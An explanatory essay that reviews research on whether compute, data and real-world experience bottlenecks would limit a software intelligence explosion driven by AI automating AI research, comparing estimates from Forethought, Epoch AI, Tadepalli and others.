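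*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. It uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one estimate, researchers and computing power replace each other easily. In the other, which accounts for experiments having to grow with the newest AI models, the elasticity is close to zero. The same data can therefore support anything from an intelligence explosion to no speed-up.

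*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates that unlimited thinking might speed up progress about 30-fold at most. An elasticity of substitution of 0.83 between thinking and experiments gives roughly this limit if the two have equal weights. A commenter on the article objected that such limits depend too much on the starting point. If researchers had only an abacus, the formula could predict that modern chips would speed up AI progress only about fourfold. In fact, the computing power available for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold since 2012. The objection is a good reason to distrust a precise limit, but it doesn't show that today's companies could make much faster progress without more chips.

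Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes another way around the bottleneck. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, which also shortens the wait for results. If experiments also ran ten times faster, the limit of 3.3 would rise to 33. On the other side, Tamay Besiroglu noted that software and hardware have improved at similar rates, as one would expect if each depends on the other. But companies that become more optimistic about AI spend more on both researchers and chips, so the two could improve together even if neither depended on the other.

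### Why the forecasts differ

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, expect AI that fully automates AI research to make software progress about eight times faster at first, with a range of two to 32. They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would then happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years would.

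Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is more sceptical, although it estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. Earlier forecasts assumed a threefold fall, so this correction alone would make an explosion look much more likely. But some innovations help more in larger training runs. In one study, switching from an older type of network to a transformer cut the computation needed about sixfold in a small training run, but 26-fold in a run 30 times larger. Some of the measured software progress may therefore come from building bigger models rather than from new research. That part would stop if computing power stopped growing.

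Better training data may explain much of the rest. Developers now pay specialists to write solutions and build practice tasks, so part of what forecasters count as better software is human knowledge gathered at great expense. An AI that took over the research would have to keep finding or producing such knowledge.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that many forecasts mistakenly count only the number of AI researchers. That approach implies that enough first-year students could do better research than one outstanding scientist. His model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computation.

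An intelligence explosion requires rapid growth in both the share of research tasks AI can do and the amount of AI work available. If AI can do half of the tasks, even an unlimited supply of AI work raises research output only about sixfold, because people still have to do the other half. If it can do 90 per cent of them, the limit is about 370-fold. But if AI becomes able to do more tasks while chips and efficiency stay the same, a developer can only spread the same amount of AI work across more tasks.

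Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, both of which must be above 1 for an explosion. When he allowed for uncertainty in his figures, both were above 1 in 49 per cent of simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent. He warns against reading 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion. His model leaves out the computing power needed to run experiments and train new models. Epoch AI gives these computing needs as its main reasons for doubt, and including them would probably lower the figure.

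The capability estimate also depends on measuring a task's difficulty by the time it takes a skilled person. By this measure, each doubling in the length of tasks that AI can complete automates about 60 per cent of the research work that people still have to do. But the models that Epoch AI tested could run experiments for days and still failed to invent a good training method. A short decision about which experiment to trust may be harder for AI than a long programming task, and an estimate based on task length would not account for this.

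### Ideas that nobody has written about

In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, Forethought expects the need for knowledge to slow progress but not stop it. Today's models understand transformers partly because people have written millions of explanations of them and programs that use them. If an AI invents a replacement for the transformer, nobody will have written such material about it. The AI could then be as good as human researchers with old techniques but worse than them with its own invention. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". Claude Fable 5's failure to reproduce a new training method, even with the paper describing the method in its prompt, may have been an early example.

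Developers face a related problem once a model surpasses the experts who teach it. Today they can improve training data by copying what the best people know, but beyond that level AI has to create better examples itself. Forethought expects this to be harder but possible. AI can produce a better solution by spending longer on a problem, and setting a hard task and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

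Forethought argues that these problems would slow every step by about the same proportion, so progress would still accelerate. For example, if each doubling took 50 per cent longer, doublings of 12, 9.5 and 7.6 months would become 18, 14.3 and 11.4 months.

This argument fails if gathering knowledge adds a fixed delay instead. If each doubling needs six months of experience that nobody can compress, the doublings take 18, 15.5 and 13.6 months, and no later one can take less than six. In a data centre, better software may shorten the experiments as well as the thinking, so the delay could shrink. But Tom Reed, a former AI governance researcher interviewed for Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, argues that even AI research requires many skills that take real-world experience to learn, such as choosing good questions and coordinating dozens of projects.

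### How machines could gather knowledge faster

Even if capability is mostly knowledge, AI could gather it much faster than people do. A developer can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow, whereas a medical school has to teach each new doctor separately. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model repair machines, and each learns one useful thing a week. If they share everything, each has access to 10,000 lessons after a week. A person learning alone at the same rate would need 192 years.

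Many of the copies would learn the same lessons, because most of the machines they repaired would have the same common faults. Sharing would help most with rare faults. Developers would also have to train the lessons into the model without damaging what it already knows, or keep them in a shared library that each copy can search.

AI can read far more than any person, but it gets most of the gain from reading existing text only once. After that, new knowledge has to come from new reasoning or observations.

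Running many trials at once helps if they don't depend on each other. With enough equipment, a thousand one-day experiments can finish in a day, but they take nearly three years if each depends on the result of the one before. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many brilliant researchers couldn't make unlimited progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for results and make some discoveries in order.

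### Learning by acting in the world

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations likewise have to learn to use AI, and that much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten and comes only from practice.

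A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. More thinking before release might have prevented some of those mistakes, but it took use in hospitals to show how serious they were. When mistakes can kill people, users also have good reason to introduce a new system slowly.

In "The Era of Experience" (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton argue that AI will soon have learned most of what it can from human data and will have to learn from the results of its own actions. A model trained only on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain events by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago might use Newton's physics. Either model would have to make predictions and test them to discover where those ideas were wrong. Silver and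 Sutton expect such learning to take AI well beyond human ability. Their view of where knowledge comes from is similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's, but they are more optimistic about what is possible.

Forethought expects AI to collect practical experience quickly once it has learned to learn as efficiently as people do. If 1,000 people in the same job recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Forethought guesses that AI could then automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion, though it admits that companies might refuse to share their data.

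But a recording shows only what happened after the choices people made. Someone who watches 300 years of surgery sees few of the mistakes that good surgeons avoid, and none of the operations nobody has tried. Recordings could help AI learn existing jobs much faster than they could help it learn new ways of doing them.

### Where new knowledge is cheap

AI can often generate new mathematical knowledge using only computation. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and produced about 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Software is nearly as well suited to this approach when a program can test the result. If a test takes ten seconds, one computer can run more than 3 million of them in a year, each building on the last. Self-play also worked because a computer could check the results.

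AI research is less favourable because a training run can take from seconds to months. Small experiments are quick, but a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Rapid self-improvement therefore depends heavily on whether AI can learn to predict the results of large runs from small ones.

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, considers feedback loops in which AI improves and produces its own chips as well as its software. Such loops could remove the limit on computing power, but building the factories and equipment, and making them work reliably, takes time. A factory's machines also have particular faults that no general theory predicts.

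More AI researchers cannot shorten a medical trial that has to follow patients for two years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that fixed delays of a few years would postpone very rapid technological progress but not prevent it. This is true if AI can run all the important trials at once. But if five treatments each depend on the results of the one before, their two-year trials alone take ten years.

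Better reasoning could still make each trial more productive. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. If AI could choose candidates well enough to raise that to five in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, even if each trial took just as long.
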